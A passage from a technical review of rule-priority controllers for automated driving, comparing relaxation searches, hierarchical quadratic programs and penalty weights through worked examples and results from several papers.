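The vehicle's own limits are always hard constraints, separate from the comfort rule. The capped cruise controller did not separate comfort from braking ability. In the tests, the comfort rule limits acceleration and braking to 2.5 m/s², but the car can reach 3.5 m/s², and the controller may use the difference once it relaxes that rule.

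The search for rules to relax works as follows:

1. List every possible set of classes, including the empty set, and sort the sets by the highest-ranked class in each.
2. Simulate the drive with nothing relaxed.
3. If some program along the way has no solution, go back to the start of the drive and relax the next set on the list.
4. Stop at the first set that works for the whole drive. Rules whose slack stayed at zero throughout do not count as relaxed.

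With three classes numbered from the lowest, the list is nothing, {1}, {2}, {1, 2}, {3}, {1, 3}, {2, 3}, {1, 2, 3}. N classes give 2^N sets, so the search may need up to 2^N passes. In the tests, each pass solved about 400 programs at roughly 0.04 seconds each, or 16 seconds in total, and two or three passes were enough. Censi and colleagues expect a full set of traffic rules to need about a dozen priority groups. Twelve classes would give 4,096 sets, and at the same speed the worst case would take about 18 hours, not counting any retuning of the tracking parameters.

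In the three-constraint example, let the minimum speed be class 1, the lane class 2 and the obstacle class 3. With nothing relaxed, there is no solution. With only the speed constraint relaxed, the lane constraint still requires u₁ ≤ 1, and the obstacle constraint then requires u₂ ≤ −1. The best command is (1, −1), with a slack of 1. The size of the slack penalty doesn't affect this result, because of all the permitted commands, (1, −1) brakes least and is closest to the nominal (0, 0). The car slows down and stays in its lane, as the ranking requires.

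The search can also stop too early. If weak brakes limit u₂ to −0.5 or more, relaxing speed alone no longer works, because one unit of steering and half a unit of braking give 1.5 and the obstacle constraint requires 2. The next set on the list contains only the lane constraint, so the minimum speed applies again and the search ends with the command (2, 0), which breaks the lane constraint by one unit. The command (1.5, −0.5) would break the lane constraint by only half a unit, though it would also break the lower-ranked speed constraint. It is better by the paper's own method of comparison, but it requires relaxing the set {1, 2}, which the search never reaches. Xiao and colleagues state that the search result satisfies the priority structure, but in this case it doesn't. Minimising the violations level by level, as the controller in the next section does, would find the better command.

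A rule's slack measures how far the controller relaxes the barrier condition, which can happen before the car breaks the rule. Suppose the minimum speed is 3 m/s, with b = v − 3 and α(b) = 0.5b, and the command is the acceleration. At 5 m/s the barrier condition allows braking at up to 1 m/s². Braking at 2 m/s² needs a slack of 1, although the car is still well above the minimum speed. A stationary car needs a slack of 1.5 at every step. The program minimises these slacks at each step, whereas the violation scores that decide between trajectories apply to the finished drive.

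### Driving with a 20-metre view

A real car has no information about the future, so Xiao and colleagues also developed an online version. In their tests, the car detects other road users only within 20 metres. Rules about particular objects, such as clearance from pedestrians, take effect when the sensors detect those objects. The rules active at any moment are still fully ranked, because removing rules from a total order leaves the others in order.

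The controller works in two stages at each time step. First, model predictive control plans a path along the lane for the next 10 seconds, taking the vehicle's limits into account but not the traffic rules. Then a series of quadratic programs with barrier conditions corrects the plan as little as possible. The controller predicts other road users' positions from their current motion and checks that each program along the horizon has a solution. If one has no solution, the controller relaxes the lowest class of rules, then the lowest two, and so on. It carries out only the first command and starts again at the next step.

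The online version keeps lower classes relaxed when it adds a higher one, so it makes at most N + 1 attempts for N classes instead of 2^N. It also avoids the early stop. In the example with weak brakes, it goes from {1} to {1, 2} and reaches (1.5, −0.5) if the lane penalty is at least as large as the speed penalty. However, the penalties now determine how the violation is divided among the relaxed classes, so their ranking is no longer strict.

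The assumption that everyone will keep moving as they are now is a strong one on a street with pedestrians. The 2026 paper on risk-aware rulebooks extends the comparison of trajectories to uncertain outcomes, and *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) applies the same idea to controller design.

Slow computation was the other obstacle to using the online version on a road. Each step took about 0.90 seconds in MATLAB on a desktop processor, during which the test car would travel 3.6 metres at its target speed of 4 m/s. Most of the computation is path planning, and Xiao and colleagues expect a faster solver to reduce it considerably.

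### Three scenes with parked vehicles

The test hierarchy has eight rules. Clearance from pedestrians ranks highest. The next four rules are staying in the drivable area, obeying the speed limit, keeping clear of parked vehicles, and keeping clear of moving vehicles. Lane keeping and comfort share the class below these, and minimum speed ranks lowest.

*Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the same work, defines each rule and its score. The speed must stay between 3 and 7 m/s. The required clearance from a parked vehicle is 0.3 metres plus 0.13 metres for every metre per second of speed, or 0.69 metres at the minimum speed and 0.43 metres at 1 m/s, so a slower car can pass through a narrower gap. The minimum-speed score is the root mean square of the shortfall, as a fraction of the minimum speed. A car that drives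 at a constant 1.5 m/s scores 0.5, and one that never moves scores 1.

In the first scenario, a parked vehicle takes up part of the car's lane, another vehicle moves in the same direction in the adjacent lane, and a pedestrian stands nearby. When no rules are relaxed, the offline search fails because the car can't keep the required distance from both vehicles at 3 m/s. When the minimum-speed rule is relaxed, the car gets past and obeys the other seven rules. Its minimum-speed score is 0.539, the same as if it had driven at a steady 1.4 m/s.

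Xiao and colleagues also use the search to judge existing trajectories. A trajectory passes if the search can't find a better one. They drew a candidate by hand for the first scenario, and it too violated only the minimum speed, but with a score of 0.682. It failed because the search found one that scored 0.539. The test fails a trajectory even when the alternative is only slightly better, so Xiao and colleagues suggest adding a "provisional pass" for close cases.

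In the first scenario, the online car stopped behind the parked vehicle and did not get past it. Xiao and colleagues explain that lane keeping outranks the minimum speed, so the controller reduces speed, to zero if necessary, before it breaks the lane-keeping rule. To compare the two versions on a drive that both could finish, they moved the parked vehicle slightly away from the lane's centre line. They did the same in the second scenario, which has two parked vehicles and two pedestrians.

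In the third scenario, a pedestrian has just got out of the parked vehicle, and even the offline car stops. Stopping breaks only the lowest-ranked rule, so the search accepts it at the first relaxation. Xiao and colleagues call this behaviour undesirable, and they also relaxed lane keeping and comfort, contrary to the ranking. The car then crossed the lane line and got past without needing to break the comfort rule.

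| Scenario | Offline, obeying the ranking | Online, obeying the ranking | Change made so that both could pass | Scores after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | passes; minimum speed 0.539 | stops | parked vehicle moved | minimum speed 0.441 offline, 0.622 online |
| 2 | passes; minimum speed 0.646 | does not pass | parked vehicles moved | minimum speed 0.528 offline, 0.722 online |
| 3 | stops | does not pass | lane keeping relaxed | lane 0.058 for both; minimum speed 0.359 offline, 0.603 online |

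The online version is slower in every scenario, which Xiao and colleagues put down to its limited view.

The stops in the first and third scenarios have different causes. In the first, the offline search found a way past inside the lane with a minimum-speed score of 0.539. A car that stands still for more than 29% of the drive scores worse than that, so a long stop is not the best trajectory under the ranking. The ranking explains why the online car didn't cross the line, but not why it didn't creep past inside the lane. The barrier's geometry may be part of the reason. When the car is directly behind the centre of a disc, steering has no immediate effect on the obstacle barrier. Moving the parked vehicle sideways takes the car out of that position and also widens the gap. In the third scenario, the search found no way past without relaxing lane keeping, and stopping was the best choice under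 the ranking.

The hand-drawn candidates show that, under a strict ranking, even a small violation of a higher rule outweighs a large violation of a lower one. In the third scenario, the candidate broke the rule on clearance from moving vehicles with a score of just 0.01, and the lane rule with 0.025. The search rejected it in favour of a trajectory with a lane score of 0.028 and a minimum-speed score of 0.742, equivalent to a steady 0.8 m/s. In the second scenario, relaxing lane keeping along with speed produced a trajectory with scores of 0.124 for the lane and 0.111 for the minimum speed. Many passengers would prefer it to the official optimum, which stays in the lane but has a minimum-speed score of 0.646. It still ranks lower, because no gain in speed can make up for the lane violation.

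### The missing rule

In the third scenario the controller followed its ranking but still drove badly. None of the eight rules required the car to make progress. The minimum speed rule came closest, but it ranked last, and its violation is limited because a car can't go slower than a standstill. The same happens in the three-constraint example if the car repeats the command (1, −1) at every step. It slows down behind the parked vehicle until it stops.

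Xiao and colleagues suggest adding a "reach goal" rule that ranks above lane keeping but below the speed limit and the rule on staying in the drivable area. The car could then cross a lane line to get past a parked vehicle, but could not speed or drive on the pavement. Two years earlier, Censi and colleagues had included a similar rule against being blocked in their own parked-vehicle example, and ranked it above both lane keeping and clearance.

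The new rule would have to go in the middle of the ranking, where additions can overturn existing preferences. That change is intended here, because stopping has to become worse than crossing the line. But because additions can have this effect, a designer can't complete a hierarchy one rule at a time and rely on earlier test results. Xiao and colleagues did not test the remedy, and they say that which rules make a hierarchy complete is still being researched.

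Reaching a goal is also awkward to express as a CBF, because a barrier keeps a condition true at all times, whereas a car has to reach its destination only at some time. Xiao and colleagues note this difference, and all eight of their rules are conditions to be kept at all times. Ranking minimum speed above lane keeping would avoid the problem in the three-constraint example. The search would relax lane keeping first and arrive at (2, 0), which takes the car past the obstacle. On a road, however, the same ranking would send the car over the line whenever the traffic ahead dropped below 3 m/s, even for a moment at a red light, if the higher-ranked rules allowed it. Drivers cross the line to pass a parked vehicle but wait behind a queue, and no fixed ranking of lane keeping and minimum speed produces both behaviours.

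### Orders that change with the situation

Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026), in *ScenicRules*, provide a benchmark in which the ranking can differ from scene to scene. It contains 19 rules, including several that the 2021 hierarchy lacks, such as time to collision, lane centring and progress towards a goal. There are more than 10³⁵ possible partial orders of 19 rules, most of them difficult to interpret or justify. The benchmark therefore sorts the rules into seven groups and ranks the groups:

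- safety-critical rules, such as avoiding collisions
- road compliance, such as staying on the correct side
- safety-enhancing rules
- precautionary measures
- social interpretability, which makes the car's behaviour predictable to others
- progress
- passenger comfort

Moving a group up or down the ranking also moves all the rules in it. For an ambulance on duty, progress can move above road compliance, so it may drive against traffic. At a busy junction, where hesitation confuses other drivers, social interpretability can move up. A car with weak brakes should keep a greater distance, so precautionary and safety-enhancing rules become more important.

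Cars already on the road also show different priorities. Chang and colleagues describe a Waymo car in Austin that swerved into the next lane, almost reaching oncoming traffic, when a scooter rider fell in front of it, and a Tesla that entered the oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle. They interpret the Tesla's manoeuvre as ranking passenger comfort above staying on the correct side of the road, which few designers would choose as a general rule.

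Chang and colleagues tested whether a ranking matches human judgement using Reasonable Crowd, a dataset of 92 scenes. Each scene has several possible trajectories, and people had compared pairs of them and chosen the one they preferred. The default order puts safety-critical rules first, followed by road compliance, safety-enhancing rules, social interpretability and precautionary measures. This order agreed with the human preference on 80.9% of pairs. A random forest, a standard machine-learning method, agreed on 82.3% after being trained on the human judgements. Perfect agreement is unlikely because people disagree among themselves. The typical annotator agreed with the overall preference about 84% of the time.

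Chang and colleagues then let the order vary between scenes. Safety-critical rules stayed on top, and a search swapped the other groups until agreement stopped improving. Agreement rose to 85.1% when only neighbouring groups could swap and to 86.0% when any two could, the highest that any reordering of these groups can achieve. In one scene, several pedestrians walk up close to the car. The default order favours changing lanes to give them more room, but most people preferred the car to hold its course because the pedestrians had caused the problem. Moving social interpretability above the safety-enhancing rules produces the choice most people preferred. Chang and colleagues suggest that the rules should also consider who is responsible for a violation, an idea similar to the at-fault collisions in the first rulebooks.

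These figures show that the best order depends on the scene. They don't show that a car could work out the right order itself, because the search chose each order using the same human judgements that were then used to score it. Even so, about 14% of pairs remained wrong, and no reordering of the groups can fix them.

The wording of the rules accounts for some of the disagreement. For example, the default rule on staying on the correct side applies to the car's whole body. When Chang and colleagues applied it only to the car's centre, 69 preferences changed and agreement fell from 81.0% to 79.0%. Changing the definition of which vehicles are in front or to the side altered only 23 preferences but changed the deciding rule in 251 cases, so a ranking can produce the expected preference through a different rule than expected.

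The comparison with human judgement does not resolve the parked-vehicle problem, because limitations of the dataset forced Chang and colleagues to exclude progress and comfort. They argue that the omission does no harm, since both groups rank lowest by default. But the default order has the same flaw as the 2021 hierarchy, because it places progress below lane keeping and so ranks stopping behind a parked vehicle above crossing the line to pass it. Chang and colleagues present the default only as a baseline for users to adapt, and users would have to change it to let the car pass.

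The benchmark also tests driving software in 200 common scenes, chosen to cover a wide range of manoeuvres, and 27 near-accidents that a language model helped to reconstruct from Californian collision reports. For each scene, a search tries 30 combinations of settings, such as speeds and distances, to find violations. Each violated rule adds to an error value. A rule's weight doubles for every rule ranked below it, so in a total order one rule outweighs all those below it combined. The two agents tested were a simple planner that follows a given path and a policy trained by trial and error. In common scenes without pedestrians, the policy broke at least one rule in 96.9% of runs and the planner in 76.6%, but their average errors were almost the same, at 0.134 and 0.127. This suggests that most of the policy's extra violations were of low-ranked rules. In near-accidents without pedestrians,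 the planner did much worse, with an error of 0.470 against the policy's 0.252. Neither agent used a ranking to choose its commands, so the results don't show whether a controller like Motional's would do better.

Letting the order of the rules vary also gives designers more to justify. *An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (2024) points out that a rulebook and the choice between rulebooks both rest on assumptions about the situation, and that designers need to document these assumptions. ISO 21448, a safety standard for automated driving, requires designers to be able to trace a specification back to its origins.

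ScenicRules applies one rule order to a whole scene. A controller that changed the order while driving would face a further difficulty. Suppose an ambulance is on the wrong side of the road when the emergency call ends, and road compliance moves back above progress. The ambulance is now outside the safe set for road compliance, so that rule's invariance guarantee does not apply. The barrier condition will push the ambulance back towards its own side, and if a line of cars is in the way, it will wait for a gap only because collision avoidance ranks higher.

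## Strict priority by a sequence of optimisations: a steering controller with six levels

The offline search at Motional chooses which classes of rules to relax before it minimises their violations, so it can settle on a worse command than necessary. Arnström and Garofalo (2025), in *Prioritized Constraints in Optimization-Based Control*, describe a controller that works down the ranking from the top. It finds the smallest possible violation at each level and does not exceed it when handling lower levels. They tested it on the steering of a simulated car with six levels of constraints.

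### The prioritised intersection

When constraints are compatible, the commands that satisfy all of them form the intersection of their sets. An ordinary intersection is the same whichever set comes first, and it is empty when the constraints conflict. Arnström and Garofalo replace it with a prioritised intersection, in which the order matters. If Z₁ and Z₂ are sets of commands and Z₁ ranks higher, their prioritised intersection contains

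the commands u in Z₁ that minimise V₂(u)

The violation function V₂ is zero inside Z₂ and positive everywhere else. When Z₂ is defined by inequalities, V₂ is usually the sum of the squared amounts by which a command violates them. With more than two levels, the set that results from the first two becomes the higher set for the third, and so on down the ranking.

The operation has three properties:

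- The result always lies inside Z₁, so a lower constraint can never cause a violation of a higher one.
- If Z₁ and Z₂ have any commands in common, the result is their ordinary intersection. Those commands have zero violation and no other command can match that, so the ranking has no effect until there is a conflict.
- The result is empty only if Z₁ is empty.

The proof of the third property relies on the claim that some command must minimise the violation because a violation cannot fall below zero. That reasoning fails for some sets. For example, the set of numbers strictly greater than 1 has no member closest to zero. But a minimum does exist for half-spaces and their intersections, which are the sets that matter here.

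For such sets, finding the smallest violation at each level is a quadratic program. Level i solves

minimise ‖δ_i‖² subject to A_i·u ≥ c_i − δ_i, and A_j·u ≥ c_j − δ_j* for every higher level j

Here δ_i is the slack at the current level, and each δ_j* is the smallest slack found at a higher level. The top level has no slack. Once the last slack is known, a final program selects the best of the remaining commands, which in a safety filter is the one closest to the nominal command. Fixing a slack shifts the boundary of a half-space without rotating it, so the constraints remain linear at every level. Roboticists call this kind of sequence hierarchical quadratic programming.

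Several commands may achieve the same smallest slack. Arnström and Garofalo therefore add a small multiple, ρ², of the squared size of the command to each objective, which makes the solution unique. This slightly loosens the strict order. For example, a single constraint u ≥ 1 has a slack of ρ²/(1 + ρ²), or about one millionth if ρ is 0.001, even though the controller could satisfy it exactly.

### Strict answers to the three-constraint example

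When the constraints are ranked obstacle, lane, speed, the top set contains every command with u₁ − u₂ ≥ 2. Some of these commands also satisfy u₁ ≤ 1, so the lane constraint needs no slack. Together, these two constraints require u₂ ≤ −1, so the smallest possible slack for the speed constraint is 1. Only the command (1, −1) achieves this, so the car brakes and stays in its lane.

If speed ranks above the lane, the second step keeps only the commands with u₂ ≥ 0, and the obstacle constraint then forces u₁ to be at least 2. The smallest lane slack is 1 and the answer is (2, 0), so the car keeps its speed and leaves the lane.

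The three constraints can be ranked in six orders, but these give only three answers, because any two of the constraints are compatible and only the lowest-ranked one is violated. If the obstacle constraint ranks last, the answer is (1, 0), which violates it by one unit. In all six orders, a single command remains before the final program runs, so the nominal command does not affect the answer.

The method also avoids the early stop in Motional's offline search. Suppose again that weak brakes limit u₂ to −0.5 or more, and that this actuator limit ranks first, followed by the obstacle, lane and speed constraints. The obstacle constraint then requires u₁ to be at least 1.5, so the smallest possible lane slack is 0.5. The method returns (1.5, −0.5), whereas the search stopped at (2, 0) and violated the lane constraint by 1.

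### Steering past three obstacles

In Arnström and Garofalo's test, the controller controls only the lateral position of a car that moves at constant speed. The car follows a bicycle model, which treats each pair of wheels as a single wheel. The controller uses model predictive control to plan 0.3 seconds ahead, in 30 steps of 10 milliseconds.

| Level, highest first | Constraint |
|---|---|
| 1 | Steering angle within 30° either way, the mechanical limit |
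| 2 | Front and rear tyre slip angles within 8° |
| 3 | Lateral position within the edges of the road |
| 4 to 6 | Three obstacles, each of which limits the lateral position to a given range for a given time |

A tyre's slip angle is the angle between the direction it points and the direction it moves. If this angle is too large, the car loses grip, so the second level limits the angle to keep the car controllable.

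The researchers ran three scenarios with the obstacles ranked differently. The obstacle constraints conflict, so no path satisfies them all. The controller violated the lower-ranked ones where it had to, and the car took a different path in each scenario. The calculation, including the final program that steers the car towards the middle of the road, always finished within the 10 milliseconds available for each step. It took longer when there were more conflicts to resolve.

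According to Arnström and Garofalo, two existing solvers for such hierarchies, lexls and NIPM, would have been too slow. On random problems with ten levels and 50 unknowns, their own solver was faster than both, and its lead grew as the share of inequalities rose. The older solvers are mainly used for robots with equality constraints, such as holding a hand at an exact position, whereas most driving constraints are inequalities. The new solver also saves time by starting each level from the constraints that were active in the solution to the level above.

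The order of the levels is questionable. In their introduction, Arnström and Garofalo rank avoiding collisions above staying on the road, but their test reverses this order. Under strict priority, the simulated car would hit an obstacle squarely to avoid crossing the edge of the road by a centimetre. That is reasonable on a bridge or if the obstacle is a cardboard box, but wrong if the obstacle is a pedestrian and the road has a flat grass verge. Motional's hierarchy ranks clearance from pedestrians above staying in the drivable area, and clearance from vehicles below it. The obstacles in the test have ranks but no types, and the car cannot brake. The test shows that the controller can follow a six-level order in time, but not that this order would be safe on a road.

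The same calculation works for barrier conditions because it requires only that the constraints be linear in the commands. In the linear car model, each future position is a constant plus a weighted sum of the steering angles up to that moment, so a limit on position is a linear constraint on the 30 planned steering angles. A barrier condition, A·u ≥ c, is a linear constraint on the current command. A safety filter can therefore run the same sequence of optimisations with two unknowns, steering and acceleration, instead of 30.

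But the slacks measure different things. In the predictive controller, the slack on an obstacle is the distance in metres by which the planned path enters the forbidden range. In a filter, as in Motional's controller, the slack measures how far the barrier condition is relaxed, not how far the car breaks the rule.

### Barrier conditions in a hierarchy

*Hierarchical Relaxation of Safety-critical Controllers* (Lee, Kim and Ames, 2023) had already combined CBFs with ranked programs for a four-legged robot crossing a cluttered area. The top barrier is a hard constraint. For each lower barrier, the controller first computes the command that would satisfy that barrier alone and how fast the barrier function would change under it. It then looks for a command that comes close to this reference rate while obeying the top barrier. With more levels, it repeats the process, fixing the slack found at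 each level before moving to the next.

Each of these programs also penalises distance from the nominal command, so the slack it fixes is larger than the minimum. In the three-constraint example with the obstacle first, the lane second and equal weights, the method gives about (0.67, −1.33). The nominal command (0, 0) already satisfies the lane constraint, so the reference has no steering. The program therefore penalises even the steering that the lane constraint allows, and the car brakes harder than under the strict answer, (1, −1).

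Lee and colleagues fix each rate with an equality, so fixing the slacks also removes more freedom than it does in Arnström and Garofalo's method. In a car with two commands, two such equalities usually determine both commands, and a barrier ranked fourth would then have no influence.

Lee and colleagues tested the method on an A1 robot. Heavy boxes filled the more dangerous of two regions, and the other was artificial turf with a lighter box in the middle. They compared the hierarchy with a simpler program that kept the barrier for the more dangerous region hard and gave the other barrier a slack. The robot reached its goal with both programs, but it avoided the light box only with the hierarchy and bumped into it with the simpler program. The result depended on the weights, which they chose by simulating random samples. When the weights on the lower-priority barrier were too large, the simulated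 robot strayed so far from its path that it had difficulty returning.

Xie, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Safety-critical Control with Control Barrier Functions*, handle each goal in a separate optimisation program. The first finds the smallest slack on the barrier condition, the second finds the smallest slack on the control Lyapunov condition for the performance goal, and the third picks the command closest to the nominal one. The scheme extends to any number of levels. Because even the safety condition has a slack, the controller always has a command within the actuator limits.

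In a cruise-control simulation, the car ahead travelled at 14 m/s, and acceleration and braking were limited to 0.3 times gravity. When the following car started outside its safe set, the ordinary program with a hard barrier soon had no solution, because it required more braking than the limit allowed. Another method, which lets the optimiser vary the rate in the barrier condition, always produced a command but led to a collision in one scenario. The nested programs brought the car back towards the safe set.

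In another simulation, a point-like vehicle had to pass six round obstacles. Xie and colleagues gave the highest priority to the obstacle with the lowest barrier value, so the ranking changed as the vehicle moved. The vehicle reached its goal without a collision. However, if two obstacles whose constraints conflict swap ranks, a strict controller abruptly switches from violating one constraint to violating the other.

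*Control Barrier Functions Solved with Hierarchical Quadratic Programming* by Luo, Jakobsen and colleagues (2026) shows the effect of swapping two levels most clearly. The researchers programmed a seven-jointed robot arm to work with a person holding a handle at its end. Joint limits and collision avoidance were hard constraints. Below them, the researchers ranked three goals in this order: keeping the intended force at the handle, limiting the arm's kinetic energy with a CBF, and staying close to the nominal command in the part of the joint motion that does not affect the handle. They then swapped the first two goals.

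When the handle force ranked first, the arm kept exactly the intended force, but its energy temporarily exceeded the limit. Ranking the energy limit first kept the arm's energy within the limit but changed the force at the handle. The researchers tested this second ranking on the real arm with a simulated push and pull of up to 25 newtons, so the comparison did not involve a person.

This method suits a seven-jointed arm better than a car. Controlling the position and orientation of the handle uses six of the arm's degrees of freedom, which leaves one for lower-ranked goals. A car has only steering and acceleration, so one or two conflicts near the top of the ranking can leave no freedom for the lower levels.

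Luo and colleagues also point out that at least one control input must satisfy all the hard constraints, and they suggest guiding the human operator away from states where none would, for instance through a virtual-reality headset. Arnström and Garofalo's controller avoids this problem because its top level contains only the steering limit, which some steering angle always satisfies.

### What strict priority costs

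A ranking with p levels needs p − 1 programs to find the slacks and one more to choose the command. When no constraints conflict, the controller can skip the sequence and solve the ordinary program, because the two give the same result. The controller therefore needs the full sequence only during a conflict, when the car has the least time to spare.

A strict controller can also jump from one command to a very different one. *Reformulations of Quadratic Programs for Lipschitz Continuity* (2025) explains that a quadratic program with several constraints can have a discontinuous solution even when the constraints change smoothly. The usual safeguards are conditions on the active constraints, such as linearly independent normals. The paper instead proposes restricting the program to a smaller set of commands that changes smoothly with the state.

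A variant of the three-constraint example shows how strict priority produces a jump. As the car draws level with the obstacle, braking does less and less to increase the distance between them. The obstacle constraint is therefore u₁ − θu₂ ≥ 2, where θ falls from 1 towards zero as the car approaches, and u₂ must lie between −5 and 5. The order of priority is obstacle, lane, speed.

At θ = 1, the answer is (1, −1). At θ = 0.2, the car must brake as hard as it can, at −5, to stay in its lane. At θ = 0.01, full braking reduces the lane violation only from 1 to 0.95, but the controller still brakes fully because staying in the lane outranks speed. At θ = 0, braking no longer helps, and the acceleration jumps from −5 to 0. Just past the obstacle's centre, where θ is negative, speeding up increases the distance, so the controller accelerates at 5. Arnström and Garofalo's small extra term would replace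 the jump with a very steep change, but passengers would hardly notice the improvement.

The strict order itself causes the full braking at θ = 0.01. Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026) give a similar example with two costs in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*. Under strict priority, a trajectory with costs of 3.005 and 100 is preferred to one with costs of 3.006 and 2. To avoid this, they sort violations into intervals, so that nearly equal violations count as equal and the next rule determines the choice. Larger intervals make the controller less sensitive but allow larger violations of the higher rule.

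A sequence of programs also needs a total order of levels, because each level optimises only over the solutions left by the levels above. A designer with no reason to rank two constraints must either invent an order or put both on one level. Constraints on the same level have their squared violations added, which requires a common scale. In the three-constraint example, putting lane and speed on one level below the obstacle gives (1.5, −0.5), the same compromise as two soft constraints with large equal penalties.

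### One instant or a whole trajectory

A safety filter applies its ranking only to the next command. Suppose a car could avoid an obstacle by crossing the lane line slightly now or by a lot in two seconds. A filter that ranks the lane constraint above speed will keep the car in its lane as long as some command can do so, which may lead to the larger crossing later. Following a strict order at every instant therefore doesn't guarantee the best overall drive under that order.

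Halder and colleagues apply strict priority to whole trajectories, in this case 3-second plans. They write the rules in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about when conditions must hold. It can express "always stay in the lane", which an ordinary barrier can also enforce, and "make progress at some point", which would require a barrier that changes over time. Under the second rule, the car can slow down without penalty if it makes progress before the plan ends.

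In their opening example, a car is behind a broken-down vehicle, and the rules in order of priority are collision avoidance, progress and lane keeping. Each trajectory gets a whole-number score on every rule, with zero meaning no violation. The best of five trajectories passes the vehicle and returns to the lane, with scores of 0, 1 and 1. Another stays in the lane but makes little progress, and scores 0, 5 and 0. One that hits the vehicle scores 1, 4 and 0.

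The planner then combines each trajectory's scores into one binary number, with the digits for the highest-ranked rule first. The three trajectories get 5, 20 and 48, and the planner chooses the one with the smallest number. A solver that handles only one objective can therefore apply the whole ranking without solving a separate problem for each level.

The planner took 0.38 seconds on average to find a plan with 12 ranked rules, across 1,750 scenarios from CommonRoad, a collection of simulated traffic scenes. Halder and colleagues also tried optimising one level at a time, which took 4.9 seconds on average and found no solution in 51.3% of the scenarios. When it found one, the quality was almost the same.

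These failures are little evidence about hierarchical quadratic programs, because they come from the way the planner searches. It samples possible trajectories at random, and the level-by-level version discards every sample that does worse on a higher rule than the best result so far, which sometimes leaves none. With linear constraints, an exact solver always has a solution at the next level, because the previous level's solution is still allowed. The faster planner isn't ready for the road either, since it takes 0.38 seconds and its plans are updated every 0.2 seconds.

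Planning whole trajectories does not correct a bad ranking. The list of 12 rules puts lane keeping sixth and keeping to the schedule last, so the car would again wait behind a broken-down vehicle rather than cross the line, unlike the car in the opening example.

A short plan can also lead to a dead end. Jia and How (2026), in *Steering Generative Robot Policies with Lexicographic Preferences*, tested a simulated delivery robot that should keep off lawns unless the alternative is a kerb it cannot climb. A neural network proposes short paths. Their method adjusts each path to avoid the lawn without increasing the risk of getting stuck, then picks one of the adjusted paths by the same order of priority. For longer rankings that conflict, they propose minimising the slacks in strict order, as Arnström and Garofalo do, but their tests had only two levels and did not need this.

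The robot drove 60 routes three times each. On average, it reached its goal on 56 of them and drove 2.6 metres per route on grass. With weighted sums of the two costs, it reached its goal on at most 51 routes and drove at least 6.3 metres per route on grass. Jia and How attribute the advantage to the varying length of the routes, since a weight that preserves the priority order on a short route may fail to do so on a long one. In tests with robot arms, where the costs varied less, a well-chosen weight did equally well.

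The delivery robot failed on 12 of its 180 drives. In three of them, it followed the ranking along each short path and ended up where it had to climb back onto the pavement to reach the goal, which it couldn't do.

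## Penalty weights: a rule-aware planner tested on 150 Waymo scenarios

A strict controller solves several optimisations in a row at every step. A common shortcut is to solve only one, with a slack for each level and a weight on each slack that is far larger than the weight on the level below. Some predictive planners work this way, and so do some safety layers built into neural networks. In a safety filter, the program would be

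minimise ‖u − u_nom‖² + p₁δ₁² + p₂δ₂² + … with p₁ ≫ p₂ ≫ …

The program has a solution whenever the hard constraints are compatible, but the weights only bias the controller towards following the ranking and don't enforce it.

### A bias towards the ranking

In the three-constraint example, suppose the obstacle constraint is hard, the lane slack has a weight of 100 and the speed slack has a weight of 10. The strict answer for this order is (1, −1), which keeps the car in its lane. The weighted program returns about (1.089, −0.911), so the car leaves its lane by 0.089 units although it doesn't need to.

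Moving along the edge of the obstacle constraint from (1, −1) to (1 + a, −1 + a) raises the lane penalty from zero to 100a² and lowers the speed penalty from 10 to 10(1 − a)², a drop of about 20a. When a is small enough, 100a² is much smaller than 20a, so a small step over the lane line always reduces the total. The best a is 10/112. Raising the lane weight to 10,000 reduces the violation to about 0.001, but no finite weight reduces it to zero.

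The lane violation also grows with the size of the conflict. If the obstacle constraint required 20 units instead of 2, the strict answer would be (1, −19), while the weighted solution would brake less and leave the lane by 1.86 units.

Allowing this trade-off makes braking smoother. The strict controller's braking jumps from full to zero as the car draws level with the obstacle. With weights of 100 and 10, braking peaks at about 1.5 units and fades gradually to zero, but the car is half a unit over the lane line at the peak, where the strict controller would still keep it in its lane.

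For any two outcomes, a weighted sum gives the same preference as the strict order if the ratio between the weights is large enough, but the ratio needed depends on the pair. In Halder and colleagues' example of two trajectories that almost tie on the first cost, a weighted sum agrees with strict priority only if the first cost is weighted more than 98,000 times as heavily as the second. Penlington, Zanardi and colleagues (2024), in *Lexicographic Descent*, point out that in general no finite set of weights works for every pair, and that very large weights make the optimisation numerically unstable. Halder's planner can encode a ranking in one number only because its scores are whole numbers within a limited range.

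Penlington and colleagues instead increase the ratios gradually while the solver runs. They tested this on a planner with five ranked rules, in 15 variants of a scene where a vehicle cuts in and brakes to join a traffic jam. Arriving on time ranked above lane keeping, so the car should have moved to the free lane. A strict sequence using the same underlying solver stayed behind the traffic in all 15 variants. Their method changed lanes in 14 and did better under the ranking in 13. The problem of planning a path around other vehicles can have several locally best solutions, and a sequence that leaves out the lower rules at first can get stuck in a poor one. A CBF filter's quadratic program doesn't have this problem, because any local optimum is also the best solution overall.

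### Linear penalties and the Lagrange multiplier

Quadratic penalties leave a violation even when the constraints don't conflict. Without the lane constraint, (2, 0) in the example satisfies both remaining constraints. With a quadratic weight p on speed, the filter still brakes by 2/(2 + p) units, because braking reduces the steering correction and the penalty on a small violation is tiny.

A linear penalty, pδ instead of pδ², adds the same amount to the objective for every unit of violation. It prevents violation if the weight p is at least as large as the constraint's Lagrange multiplier, which is the rate at which the minimum objective value falls as the constraint is relaxed. If the car may brake by a small amount ε, the best command becomes (2 − ε, −ε) and the objective falls from 4 to about 4 − 4ε, so the multiplier is 4. Once the linear weight reaches 4, relaxing the constraint no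 longer lowers the total objective, and the filter returns exactly (2, 0).

| Weight on speed | Violation with a quadratic penalty | Violation with a linear penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.333 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.167 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.020 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.002 | 0 |

A penalty with this property is called exact. The usual reference for exact penalties in predictive control is *Soft Constraints and Exact Penalty Functions in Model Predictive Control* (Kerrigan and Maciejowski, 2000). The multiplier changes with the state, so an engineer must choose a weight large enough for every situation. *An Exterior/Interior-point Approach to Infeasibility in Model Predictive Control* cautions that the penalty may not be exact if its linear term is too small, and that a large linear term can do harm.

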